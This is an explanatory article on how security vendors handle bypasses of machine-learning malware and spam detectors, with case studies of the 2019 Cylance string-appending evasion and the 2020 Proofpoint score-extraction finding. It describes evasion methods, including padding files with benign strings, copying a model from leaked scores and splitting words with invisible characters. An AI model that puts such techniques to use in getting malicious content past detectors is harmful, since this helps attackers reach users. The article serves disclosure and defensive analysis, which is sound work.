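# How Security Vendors Respond When Their Machine-Learning Detectors Are Bypassed

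## How learned detectors decide, and what happens to a bypass report

A learned detector is the part of a security product that classifies inputs using a model trained on harmful and harmless examples rather than handwritten rules. Antivirus programs run such models on files, mail filters on messages, and chatbot makers on users' prompts. All of these models make mistakes. In an evasion, or bypass, someone exploits those mistakes by changing a malicious input so that it gets past the detector but remains harmful.

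Security researchers sometimes publish the evasions they find. Some vendors have responded by repairing the model, some by blocking the published samples, and some by disputing that the finding was serious. People disagree about whether an evasion is a defect that the vendor must repair or one of the errors that any statistical detector makes. Much of this disagreement depends on how the detector reached its wrong verdict.

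### From file to verdict

Detection starts with a parser, code that separates a file into its parts according to the file's format. The parser takes measurements of the file, called features. The model combines these into a single score, and the product blocks the file if the score is above a set threshold. BlackBerry (2019) described the same sequence of parser, features and algorithm when it explained a bypass of its Cylance antivirus.

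*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset, gives an idea of what the features are. It turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some are plain facts such as the file's size. Others record its entropy (how random its bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted content), the fields of its header, and matches for 76 text patterns that hint at what the program does. Another 88 record errors and warnings from the parser, because malware often breaks the rules of the format.

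When the parser cannot read a file, the product still has to return a verdict. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers must decide in advance what that verdict will be. Treating unreadable files as malicious raises false alarms, but treating them as clean lets some malware in.

Choosing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Some clean programs look like malware and some malware looks clean, so the scores of the two groups overlap, and lowering the threshold blocks more of both. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the original EMBER classifier, a widely used research model, caught more than 98.2% of malware with false alarms under 1% of clean files. With false alarms under 0.1%, it caught somewhat more than 92.99%. The stricter limit therefore raised the share of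 missed malware from under 2% to about 7%.

These percentages can amount to thousands of errors. Joyce and colleagues' newer model catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. On their test set of 303,000 clean files and as many malicious ones, that is about 3,000 false alarms and nearly 17,000 misses. Many uses need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The dataset also includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. Misses are routine for these products, and vendors can fairly say so when someone reports another.

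Commercial products also rarely rely on a single model. Vendors keep their designs secret, but Ponte and colleagues infer a typical order from what the companies disclose. The product first checks the file against signatures, which are rules that each match one known sample or pattern and take hundredths of a second to check. It usually also checks a list of known clean files at this stage. Next, a model examines the file without running it. Finally, a second model judges how the program behaves when it runs in an isolated environment, which is the slowest step and can take several seconds. To save time, Ponte and colleagues' own design gives the first model two thresholds, so that it passes files with very low scores, blocks files with very high ones, and sends only the doubtful ones on to the behavioural check. An attacker who gets a file's score below the lower threshold therefore avoids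 the behavioural check as well. In other designs that check might still catch the file, so fooling one model doesn't necessarily mean getting past the whole product.

### An invented detector

Suppose a very small detector reads three features. Let *p* be 1 if the file is packed (compressed so that its code is unreadable until it runs) and 0 if it is not. Let *m* be the number of functions it uses to write into other programs' memory, and *h* the number of phrases it contains that are common in well-known legitimate software. The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

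score = 3*p* + 2*m* − 0.5*h*

The product blocks any file that scores 5 or more. The negative weight the model learned for familiar phrases is reasonable, because clean programs in the training examples were full of them and most malware was not.

A malicious file is packed, uses two of the memory functions and contains two familiar phrases. It scores 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, and the product blocks it. Its author then pastes four more familiar phrases after the end of the program, where Windows ignores them when it loads the file. The score drops to 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 and the product allows the file, though the program's behavior has not changed.

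Two more files help to compare the possible repairs. One is a variant of the malware that has the same code and eight familiar phrases, and it scores 3. The other is a legitimate game whose copy protection makes it look suspicious. Like the variant, it is packed, uses two memory functions and contains eight familiar phrases, so it also scores 3.

| What the vendor does | Original malware | Padded malware | Variant | Game |
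|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 5) | block | pass | pass | pass |
| Adds a signature for the padded file | block | block | pass | pass |
| Lowers the threshold to 4 | block | block | pass | pass |
| Lowers the threshold to 3 | block | block | block | block |
| Retrains; weight on phrases becomes −0.1 (threshold 5) | block | block | block | block |

The signature takes little work to add and is safe because it blocks only the reported file, but the variant still gets through. A signature for a stretch of the malicious code would catch both files until the malware's author packed the code differently and changed its bytes. A signature either matches or doesn't, so the vendor has no cut-off to adjust. Ponte and colleagues note that if a signature causes too many false alarms, the vendor can remove it or use its matches as features for a model.

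Lowering the threshold to 4 works no better than the signature here, and lowering it to 3 flags the customer's game. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on new or altered data, catches both the padded file and its variant but also flags the game. If the vendor adds padded malware to the training examples, the model learns to give familiar phrases little weight, and the padded file now scores 6.4, while the variant and the game both score 6.2. Raising the threshold to 6.3 would clear the game but also let the variant through. The game and the variant have identical features, so no choice of weights can tell them apart. The vendor would need a new feature, such as whether the phrases sit in a part of the file that the program uses.

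*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes a more radical option, which is to build the detector around a function that never falls when its inputs rise. In the example, every feature would have a weight of zero or more, so added text could never lower a score. But with a weight of zero on phrases, all four files score 7, so the score can't distinguish them. The paper's experiments showed a similar tradeoff between robustness and detection in real models.

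Real detectors are far more complicated than a weighted sum, and some are much more easily misled by added content than others. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 models on the same files and attacked them by overwriting part of the header or inserting content, some of it from harmless programs. Two of the models scored 0.99 out of 1 for accuracy on ordinary test files. Against the altered malware, one scored 0.80 and the other, which reads raw bytes, scored 0.18. Any model can be fooled, but that is a weaker excuse when a model is fooled much more easily than others. The benchmark also shows why vendors retrain even without a bypass report. When the same two models were trained on files from 2017 or earlier and tested on files dated 2019 to 2022, their scores fell to 0.78 and 0.52.

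### Four things that people call a bypass

The padded file is an example of misleading the model. The parser read it correctly and every part of the product ran as its developers intended, but the verdict was wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to get the prediction they want, as a violation of integrity.

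Copying a model is different from bypassing it, although reports often mention the two together. Someone who can submit many files and see the verdicts or scores can work out roughly how the model weighs its features, or build an imitation of it. NIST calls this model extraction and classifies it under privacy because it leaks information about the model. Extraction doesn't itself get malware past the detector, but a copy lets an attacker test changes at leisure. In experiments on layered detectors by Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, attackers who knew more about the system produced more effective evasions.

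A parser flaw is a coding error in how the scanner unpacks or reads a file. It may give the model the wrong material, or none, instead of the harmful content, and a programmer can often correct it without changing the model. Whether a scanner's failure to read a file counts as a security flaw can be disputed. In March 2026 CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes vulnerability notes, reported that antivirus scanners failed to unpack ZIP archives with a falsified header. Fifteen days later it withdrew the finding in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026). The staff had believed that the ordinary unpacking tools in Windows and Linux could open such archives, but further tests showed that only a purpose-built program could. They therefore reclassified the trick as obfuscation that crosses no security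 boundary, meaning a separation that a vendor promises to enforce. Cisco confirmed that its scanner ClamAV could not read the files and called the report "a hardening suggestion". The other 28 vendors listed in the notice had sent no statement.

Finally, an attacker may switch the product off, for instance by stopping its process or abusing a fault in its access controls, so that the detector gives no verdict. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to the traditional classifications of computer security, under which few people would doubt that such a fault is a vulnerability. Disputes are much more common when an attacker misleads the model.

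### Where a report goes

A researcher who finds a bypass normally reports it first to the vendor's security response team. Under coordinated disclosure, the report is private, and the researcher publishes once the vendor has had time to act. The response team decides whether the vendor considers the finding a flaw and whether, when and how to fix it, and no one who handles the report later can make those decisions for the vendor.

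If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors are involved, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC. Its staff may decline the case, and the common reasons CERT/CC lists are low severity, weak evidence, and a reporter who wants only a catalogue number. If they accept, they contact the vendor and plan a public note. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* schedules publication for 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though the staff can change the date. They also post statements from vendors who disagree with them. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own site, but the reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

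The catalogue number is a CVE ID, a shared name for one vulnerability in a product. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign these IDs, and a vendor is often the CNA for its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. CNAs have considerable discretion in applying this definition, and one rule specifically covers detection bypasses.

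The CNA whose remit fits best has the right of first refusal over assigning a CVE ID. Once a finding is public, if that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the question passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs. The Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another CNA assign the ID. Before publication, if the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester's recourse is a dispute procedure. If the vendor admits the vulnerability but does not want to assign an ID, another CNA with a suitable remit may do so. CERT/CC, itself a CNA, intends to assign IDs where a vendor declines. Since August 2026, a vendor loses its right of first refusal unless it offers a way to request a CVE ID without terms that would obstruct assignment or publication.

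The CNA then publishes a CVE record, which must name at least one product and the type of flaw, describe the problem and link to a public source. Anyone may contest a record, and the CNA or the programme's secretariat can mark it as disputed. A public warning does not need a CVE record. For example, CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists no CVE ID.

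Severity is a further judgement. CVSS is a standard formula that scores a vulnerability's characteristics from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* stresses that the score measures severity, not risk. NIST, which runs the database, used to add its own score to every record. In 2026 it stopped doing so routinely where the CNA had already supplied one, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* reported that April. When a vendor is its own CNA, its score is now often the only one in the record.

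A bug bounty is a programme that pays people who report flaws. The vendor sets its scope, which lists the findings it will and will not pay for. Payment is separate from repair and CVE assignment, so a vendor can fix a bypass without paying for it, or pay for one that never receives a CVE ID.

### The responses open to a vendor

A vendor that receives a credible report of an evasion can therefore respond in several ways, often in combination. It can retrain the model or change its features, and tell customers. It can add signatures for the reported samples. It can make either change without public notice (a silent fix). It can accept the facts but dispute how serious they are. It can also exclude evasions from its bug bounty and, if it is a CNA, assign or refuse a CVE ID.

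Outsiders often have trouble telling which technical response a vendor chose. A researcher who rescans the padded file will see it blocked whether the vendor added a signature, lowered the threshold or retrained the model. To distinguish between these, the researcher would also have to scan new variants and many clean programs.

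## What a vendor repairs: Cylance in 2019

A vendor can repair a machine-learning detector by changing its parser, features, model weights, allow-list of trusted programs, or verdict on a single file. Each of these changes stops different attacks and carries a different risk of blocking clean files.

A signature changes the verdict on one file without changing the model. An allow-list clears programs that the model would otherwise block by mistake. If malware gets through by resembling one of these programs, the vendor can narrow or delete that program's entry, but the false alarms that led to the entry may then return.

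Changes to the parser, features or weights affect files in general. In the invented detector described earlier, if the parser ignored everything after the end of the program, the padding would have no effect and the product would block the padded file. The legitimate game would still pass if its phrases were inside the program. Removing the phrase count from the features, or retraining the model to give it less weight, would block both the padded file and the game.

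In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the code in place. They add that when an attacker misleads a model, researchers don't know which lines of code to change. By this standard, removing a feature comes closest to a fix, because an attacker can't exploit a feature the model no longer reads. Most other repairs to a model are mitigations.

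### The bypass and the first three days

Cylance made CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that it promoted mainly for its machine learning. BlackBerry bought the company in 2019 for $1.4 billion. On 18 July of that year, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) described how two of the Sydney security company's researchers had bypassed the product. They appended text strings from an online game to known malware, which changed the score of most of the files from malicious to benign. The malicious code did not change, and the altered files ran on test machines with the product installed.

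Which repair could work depended on the cause of the bypass. After the model had scored a file, a separate check could override the result if the file closely resembled one of a few dozen program families on an allow-list, which included the game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* gave this allow-list as the reason for the model's bias. Skylight Cyber's researchers, however, thought they had little chance of imitating a listed program closely enough to trigger the override, since the comparison used thousands of features. They guessed that Cylance had at some point retrained the model to recognise the listed programs, and that the model had come to treat those programs' strings as too strong a sign that a file was safe. If they were right, deleting the game from the allow-list would not have stopped the bypass, because the error was in the model's weights.

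Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, explained in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that a model learns the attributes of good files in training. He said it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

In its first statement, on the day of publication, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed an issue that could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product" and promised an automatic hotfix within days for customers running current versions. On Sunday 21 July it narrowed this account, saying that the technique affected "one of the anti-malware components", only in certain circumstances, and was "not a universal bypass as reported". The company had already changed the scoring in its cloud service, and a new agent, the program installed on each computer, would follow in the next few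 days. Until the new agent arrived, a computer that could not reach the cloud service still depended on the old model.

### What each change could stop

BlackBerry announced three changes on 21 July. It added parser controls that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It strengthened the model "to detect when certain features become proportionally overweight". It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

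The parser controls could stop the widest range of similar attacks. If they recognise text added to the end of a finished program, they would work whichever text the attacker picks, including the strings from many other games that, according to Skylight Cyber, worked just as well. They might miss added text that looks like a normal part of the program. Cylance did not publish how the controls work, so outsiders cannot tell how much they cover.

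The change to the model seems to limit how far one kind of evidence can outweigh the rest. Skylight had found that appending the same strings several times raised the score further, which such a limit would prevent. It would do less against an attacker who slightly altered several kinds of feature, but that attack takes more effort. The researchers counted 7,000 features and judged that many of those not based on strings would be much harder to change.

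Removing features gives the most lasting protection, but only against attacks that use those features. Skylight's strings worked because the product looked up each of a file's strings in a large table, and a match could change the file's score. Once Cylance deletes an entry from the table, that string has no effect in any file or position, but attackers can still use the remaining entries. Removal can also bring back false alarms. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the bias towards games was "there for a reason", since Cylance had been getting false positives on them. BlackBerry gave no figures for detection or false alarms before and after the repair, so nobody outside the company could tell how it had affected either.

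The announcement does not mention the allow-list or make clear whether Cylance retrained the model. A vendor can drop a feature by training a new model without it or, more quickly, by feeding the existing model a constant value in its place. Permeh said that Cylance normally retrained about every six months, and he expected that retraining to fix this problem would not take long once he had the details. Ashkenazy expected it to take longer. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, he predicted that Cylance could quickly issue a block list, but that attackers would easily defeat it. He thought a real solution required choosing features differently, relying much less on strings, retraining, and rigorously validating the new model. The changes Cylance announced three days after publication went well beyond a block list and included part of what Ashkenazy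 had asked for.

The work may have continued for longer than the July announcements suggest. Dell's Threat Defense product ran on Cylance's engine. Its 14 August 2019 release fixed a problem with "local executable parsing" that had let files bypass the local scoring engine. Its 18 September release included an updated model for Windows programs, with extra protection against tampering. The parser fix came about a month before the updated model, which fits Ashkenazy's expectation that the model would be the slow part. But this is weak evidence, because Dell's notes don't mention Skylight and its releases may have come out later than Cylance's own.

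According to the same notes, after the September update the agent re-examined files that the old model had called unsafe or abnormal, but did not rescore those it had called safe. Malware that the old model had already called safe on a computer would therefore have kept that verdict there. Any vendor that repairs a model also has to decide whether to revisit the old model's decisions.

Customers can also have good reasons to delay a repair. In guidance for a related product, Dell warned that a new model might classify a file as unsafe when the old one had classified it as safe, and advised customers to test the new model before a full roll-out. Where the product quarantined files automatically, Dell also told administrators to turn off automatic agent updates when a new model came out. Customers who followed this advice avoided sudden false alarms but waited longer for protection from the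 bypass.

### How often the bypass worked

Accounts of the bypass give several success rates, most of which come from the researchers' test of 384 malicious files.

| Test | Account | Files | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylight, first test | SecurityWeek | 384 | over 83% |
| Skylight, first test | Vice | 384 | about 84% |
| Skylight, strings added several times | Skylight Cyber | 384 | 88.54% |
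| The researchers' reported rate | CERT/CC | not given | approximately 85% |
| Cylance, internal test | CERT/CC | not given | 50% |

The "over 83%" comes from SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. That figure and the one in Vice almost certainly describe the same run. Vice gives an average score of 0.63 after the change, while Skylight's post gives 750 on a scale of 1,000 for the version with repeated strings. The higher success rate, 340 of the 384 files, therefore comes from a slightly stronger attack. CERT/CC's rounded figure fits either rate. The researchers also tried the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and reported that the bypass worked on all of them.

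Cylance's 50% is too far from Skylight's rate of about 84% to be explained by chance in Skylight's sample. With 384 files, chance would move that rate by roughly four percentage points either way. Unless Cylance tested very few files, it must have used different malware, a different version of the attack or different product settings. CERT/CC passed on Cylance's figure without these details, so it's unclear which rate better describes what customers faced. Skylight took its samples from online repositories, which may not resemble the malware that reaches a typical company.

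The difference between the two figures also matters less because, as CERT/CC concluded, an attacker would need little effort to find a successful bypass on either one. Someone with two malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, has a 75% chance that at least one will get through. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can run it on their own machine, as Skylight did, and send only the files that pass.

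### "Not a universal bypass"

Cylance was literally right that the bypass was not universal, since its product still caught 44 of 384 files even in Skylight's most successful test. But Skylight had defined a universal bypass as a simple method that works on "almost any malicious executable", and its results come close to that. Skylight contrasted such a bypass with ordinary antivirus evasion, which in its researchers' experience took time and expertise for each new file. CERT/CC also wrote that the method worked on "most known-malicious files" and that unsophisticated attackers could use it.

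Cylance also argued that the technique defeated only one component. CylancePROTECT had memory defence and script control too, which might stop a malicious program after the model had passed it. Skylight's researchers ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by the product and reported that nothing blocked it. They did not say how they had configured these other components, which matters because a notice to Cylance's resellers, reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, urged customers to turn on memory protection and script control in the modes that block or terminate programs. Evidently some customers had them turned off or set only to raise alerts, which left the model as most of their protection. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and handwritten rules but that the AI took precedence. "Not universal" is accurate about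 the product at its strictest settings, but it gives too favourable a picture of the product as some people used it.

### "Fully remediated"

On 1 August CERT/CC published its note on the bypass, VU#489481. The note includes a statement from Cylance, dated the day before, that the vulnerability "was fully remediated" and that customers had received the patch automatically. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific strings that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Because it was unclear whether the patch stopped all similarly easy methods, CERT/CC advised customers to add other layers of protection, such as scanning at the mail server or web proxy.

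CERT/CC based this view on analogy and had not tested the new version. Cylance's model was a neural network, and researchers had repeatedly deceived neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. Such evidence appeared soon afterwards. *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, describes a contest at the 2019 DEF CON hacker conference whose winner evaded every model by adding plain text to Windows programs. The recent *EXE-Bench* experiments also misled models with added content, though some far less than others. Both results support CERT/CC's general expectation, but neither involved Cylance's repaired detector.

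Cylance then commissioned a test of the repair from SE Labs, a company that tests security products. On 6 September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the machine-learning features in the latest version of CylancePROTECT had detected every altered malware file in the test. SE Labs had collected common and damaging malware of several families, altered the files using Skylight's techniques and others that attackers might plausibly try, and checked whether the product blocked them or scored them as legitimate.

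This is the best evidence that the repair covered more than the published strings, but it is hard to know how much more. The announcement does not give the number of files tested. If SE Labs tried 30 and the product caught them all, as many as one in ten such files could still get through; with 300, the limit would be about one in a hundred. The announcement also does not describe the additional techniques or say whether the testers reverse-engineered the new model to look for fresh weaknesses, as Skylight had done with the old one. It gives no results for clean files, so a product that blocked everything would also have passed this test.

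SE Labs ran the test at Cylance's request. This is common in the industry and does not make the result false, but it gives the vendor some control over what the test covers. Cylance sponsored an earlier SE Labs test, in 2018, and chose the models to be tested, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *SE Labs test shows CylancePROTECT identifies and blocks threats*.

The day after the announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on Cylance's home product, Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told the researchers that the business product was safe, but they had no way to check. Skylight's report doesn't contradict SE Labs', since SE Labs had tested only the business product. Cylance's posts about the repair also named only CylancePROTECT, though the title of CERT/CC's note referred to "Cylance Antivirus Products". At best, "fully remediated" was true of one product.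 The company was more modest in its September announcement, writing that it had released "a number of mitigations".

### How alerts and catalogues recorded it

CERT/CC's note on the 2019 bypass has no CVE ID, and its severity fields are blank apart from default zeros. Cylance's product had received a CVE ID the year before for an ordinary coding flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2018-10722* (2018) describes how a user without special rights could gain full control of a computer through a folder that the product left open to changes. Cylance (2018) announced the repair and gave the corrected version's number, 1470, so customers could check whether a computer was safe. For the 2019 bypass, CERT/CC could only tell customers that any product that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have updated itself silently. However, Cylance's own account indicates that it had not yet released the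 new agent on that date.

A flaw can receive a CVE ID even if the vendor fixes it by repairing a model. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID from the same year, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

Other catalogues did record the Cylance case. Vulners (2019) has an entry dated 9 October 2019 from the threat database of FSTEC, a Russian government agency. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) links to the same Russian record, rates the bypass 7.6 out of 10 and lists no fixed version. The AI Vulnerability Database later gave the case the identifier AVID-2023-V004.

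The rating of 7.6 assumes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which would happen only if the malware ran and did as much damage as possible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a similar assumption in an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), which it emailed to subscribers on 2 August. The email warned that a remote attacker could use the flaw "to take control of an affected system". On the web page for the same alert, CISA wrote only that an attacker could bypass Cylance's detection. The agency probably corrected the page after sending the email. The web wording is accurate, because an attacker who bypasses detection still has to get the malware onto the computer and make it run. Someone who read only the email would have thought the antivirus program itself gave intruders a way in.

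### The dispute over publishing without notice

Skylight did not contact Cylance before it published. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and his colleague Shahar Zini saw the finding as "a passive bypass" and not as a software vulnerability. He said they wanted to challenge the idea that AI alone could protect a computer, and had picked Cylance because it was well known and easy to obtain. On this view, the vendor had no defect to repair in private, and customers were the ones who most needed to hear about the problem. The researchers still withheld the name of the game so that Cylance could act before attackers did, and after publication they gave the company the technical details it needed.

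Critics thought this was not enough. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the researchers "completely irresponsible" and argued that they had gained attention but damaged their credibility. Loeb also noted that advance notice protects researchers from suspicion that they hope to profit, for example by betting against the vendor's shares. BlackBerry answered more mildly, thanking researchers who disclose responsibly and encouraging them to contact the company directly.

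The two sides were partly following the customs of different fields. Spring and colleagues describe machine-learning research as working under "zero notification", meaning that researchers publish attacks on models without first warning the people who build or use them. Security researchers more often follow coordinated disclosure. Spring and colleagues thought these customs would almost certainly clash when someone published an attack on a widely used product.

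One weakness in Skylight's defence is that its researchers treated the finding as dangerous. They hid the game's name from attackers, which they had little reason to do if the finding was not a vulnerability. Cylance repeatedly called it a vulnerability, though the company disputed how far it reached. Skylight would also have lost little by warning Cylance privately. The research and writing had taken about a week, and nothing suggests that the findings would have lost their value in another month.

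It is less clear how much advance warning to Cylance would have helped customers. Cylance changed its cloud scoring within three days, perhaps faster than it would have without the publicity. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period, counted from 18 July, would have ended on 1 September, and the home product was still open to the bypass on 7 September. If Cylance had worked at the same pace in private, it would have protected business customers several weeks before publication, but home users would still have been exposed when the bypass was published.

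Skylight Cyber's September disclosure is harder to defend. The company named the game and released the list of strings in the same update that reported the home product as still vulnerable. Cylance had had seven weeks to repair the product by then, but home users had not caused the delay, and few of them had the mail filters and web proxies that CERT/CC recommended as a second line of defence.

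## How a vendor disputes severity: Proofpoint in 2020

A vendor can accept that a finding is real and still argue that it matters less than it seems. It can say that the finding affects few products or customers, that an attacker must first meet difficult preconditions, or that the resulting harm is limited. Such arguments may be correct, as Cylance's "not a universal bypass" was literally true, although critics call them downplaying, a word that suggests bad faith.

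When a vendor says a finding is more limited than reported, a reader can ask whether the claim addresses what the researchers showed, what evidence the vendor offers for it, and whether an outsider could check it. Proofpoint, a US company that filters email for businesses, replied to a finding in 2020 in enough detail that a reader can ask these questions about each of its claims.

### How scores gave the model away

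On 7 September 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers gave a talk at DerbyCon, a US hacker conference. The abstract, in DerbyCon's *42* (2019), is mostly about how red teams, who test organisations' defences by attacking them with permission, could use machine learning themselves. Pearce and Landers also released code that attacked Proofpoint's spam filter.

Proofpoint's product wrote scores from its spam model into each email's headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, some customers' mail servers returned a bounce message containing those headers, so the sender could read the scores. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, described their code as "stealing scored datasets and creating a copy-cat model for abuse". According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), the filter gave each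 word a number and treated an email as spam if the total was too low. The copy-cat model could therefore show which words raised an email's score.

Scores reveal much more than verdicts. With the invented detector described earlier, the verdicts would show only that the product blocked the original malware and passed the padded file. Someone who saw the scores, 6 and 4, could divide the two-point drop by the four added phrases and learn that each phrase lowered the score by half a point.

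This kind of model extraction was already known. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described a tension between letting people query a model and keeping it confidential, and reported successful attacks on every commercial service it examined. Those attacks aimed to produce a copy that agreed with the original on nearly all inputs. Spring and colleagues note that in special cases an attacker can recreate a model exactly, to the limit of the computer's precision. An attacker who only wants to know which words help an email get through needs a much rougher copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still treats the problem as inherent in online models, because an attacker queries the model and receives answers just as any customer does.

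A copied model is a different finding from a single email that gets through, because a signature that blocks the email doesn't affect the copy. An attacker can also test wordings on the copy first, so the vendor sees few failed attempts. The vendor can stop the leak by no longer exposing the scores, which doesn't require changing the model. However, existing copies remain useful until the model changes enough to make them inaccurate.

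How well the copy worked against the real filter is less certain. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case study from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system. The official CVE description makes a weaker claim, that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

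### What Proofpoint replied

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that researchers could model the score but argued that the finding was limited in several ways. It gave no test results for any of its claims.

Proofpoint claimed that the researchers had modelled an interim score, which the product did not use "directly" for blocking spam. This would answer the finding if the interim score had little influence on the final decision, but it could have had a large indirect influence. If a better interim score usually leads to a better final one, an attacker can work with the interim score alone. Proofpoint did not explain how its engine derived the final score from the interim one. A customer could have tested how closely the two were related by comparing interim scores with final decisions over many emails. The case study's account of a successful bypass, if accurate, suggests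 that they were closely related.

Proofpoint also pointed out that the engine, called MLX, detected only spam and played no part in blocking viruses or other malware. This does limit the harm, because an email with favourable wording and an infected attachment would still have to pass the malware scanner. A customer could test this by sending a harmless test file with different wordings. But many harmful emails carry no malware, such as those asking an accounts department to pay a false invoice. Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign whose sender used invisible characters to split words such as "funding", so that filters would not recognise them. That trick does not require a copied model, but it shows that attackers still find it worthwhile to disguise their wording.

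Proofpoint's third claim was that its newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service (SCSS), updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so an attacker could not reverse-engineer it from a batch of collected scores. This is a plausible answer to the method Pearce and Landers used, because scores from a thousand recipients would come from a thousand slightly different, changing models. But those models could still share weaknesses, since they may all have started from the same one.

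Personal models are also harder for outsiders to check. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI* that when each user's model is different, a weakness may affect only one user, but it is also harder to verify who is vulnerable and whether a repair has worked. A researcher who failed to fool SCSS for one recipient would have learned little about the other recipients' models. Proofpoint's claim may well be true, but a customer would have had little way to verify it.

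Proofpoint then listed conditions that the attack assumed, including that the company was not actively updating its spam rules, when in fact it updated them every five minutes. That frequency does not show how much each update changed. A new rule might block a recent spam campaign without changing how the model scored individual words. A copied model would become outdated only if the model itself changed, and Proofpoint did not state how often it retrained MLX. A customer could easily have checked for changes by sending the same emails through the filter every day for a month and recording whether the interim scores moved.

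Proofpoint's description of its current detection systems suggests that rules and models do change at different speeds. A new model first runs alongside the old one without affecting any email, and people must approve it before it takes over (Proofpoint, 2026). A company would find it hard to repeat that process every five minutes. However, MLX may have worked differently in 2020.

The last of the five claims was that the "vast majority" of customers ran SCSS as well as MLX. If so, most customers had a second engine that might catch an email written to evade MLX, but this didn't help those who ran only MLX. Proofpoint didn't explain how the product combined the two results or how often both engines made the same mistake, so it is unclear how much the second engine helped. It also gave no figure for "vast majority". Customers could look up their own settings, but nobody outside the company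 could count how many others ran both engines.

Proofpoint had a better argument about how attackers obtained the scores. Its product could prevent the bounce messages that exposed the scores by checking whether a recipient existed before passing an email on. The company advised customers to turn this check on, and they could confirm for themselves that the bounces had stopped. But the advice implies that some customers had left it off, and the check would not have stopped someone with a mailbox at a customer's company from reading the headers on delivered mail.

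Proofpoint also wrote that "All Proofpoint Email Protection versions are impacted", which means that customers could not protect themselves by installing a newer version. This is consistent with its other claims, since a flaw can be present in every version and do little harm in most of them.

Together, the claims make a good case that the attack was harder to carry out and less useful than the CVE description implied. Lohn and Hoffman write more generally that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail outside the laboratory, which supports Proofpoint's position. Proofpoint's claims are a weaker answer to the more basic point that the product was giving strangers information about how to write to its customers. Only the check on recipients and an optional setting that removed the headers addressed that.

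Proofpoint evidently thought the wider problem was worth studying. In 2021–22 it worked with students on a project described in Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022). According to the college, Proofpoint's classifiers "often face attacks" that change an email's contents while keeping it readable. The students built a system for testing different classifiers and defences against such attacks.

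### A CVE record with an odd date

MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run the CVE Program, assigned the ID. It reserved the ID and published the record on the same day, 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk. The record includes links to the researchers' code and slides but not the name of the person who requested the ID. Proofpoint attributed the publication to NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes CVE records.

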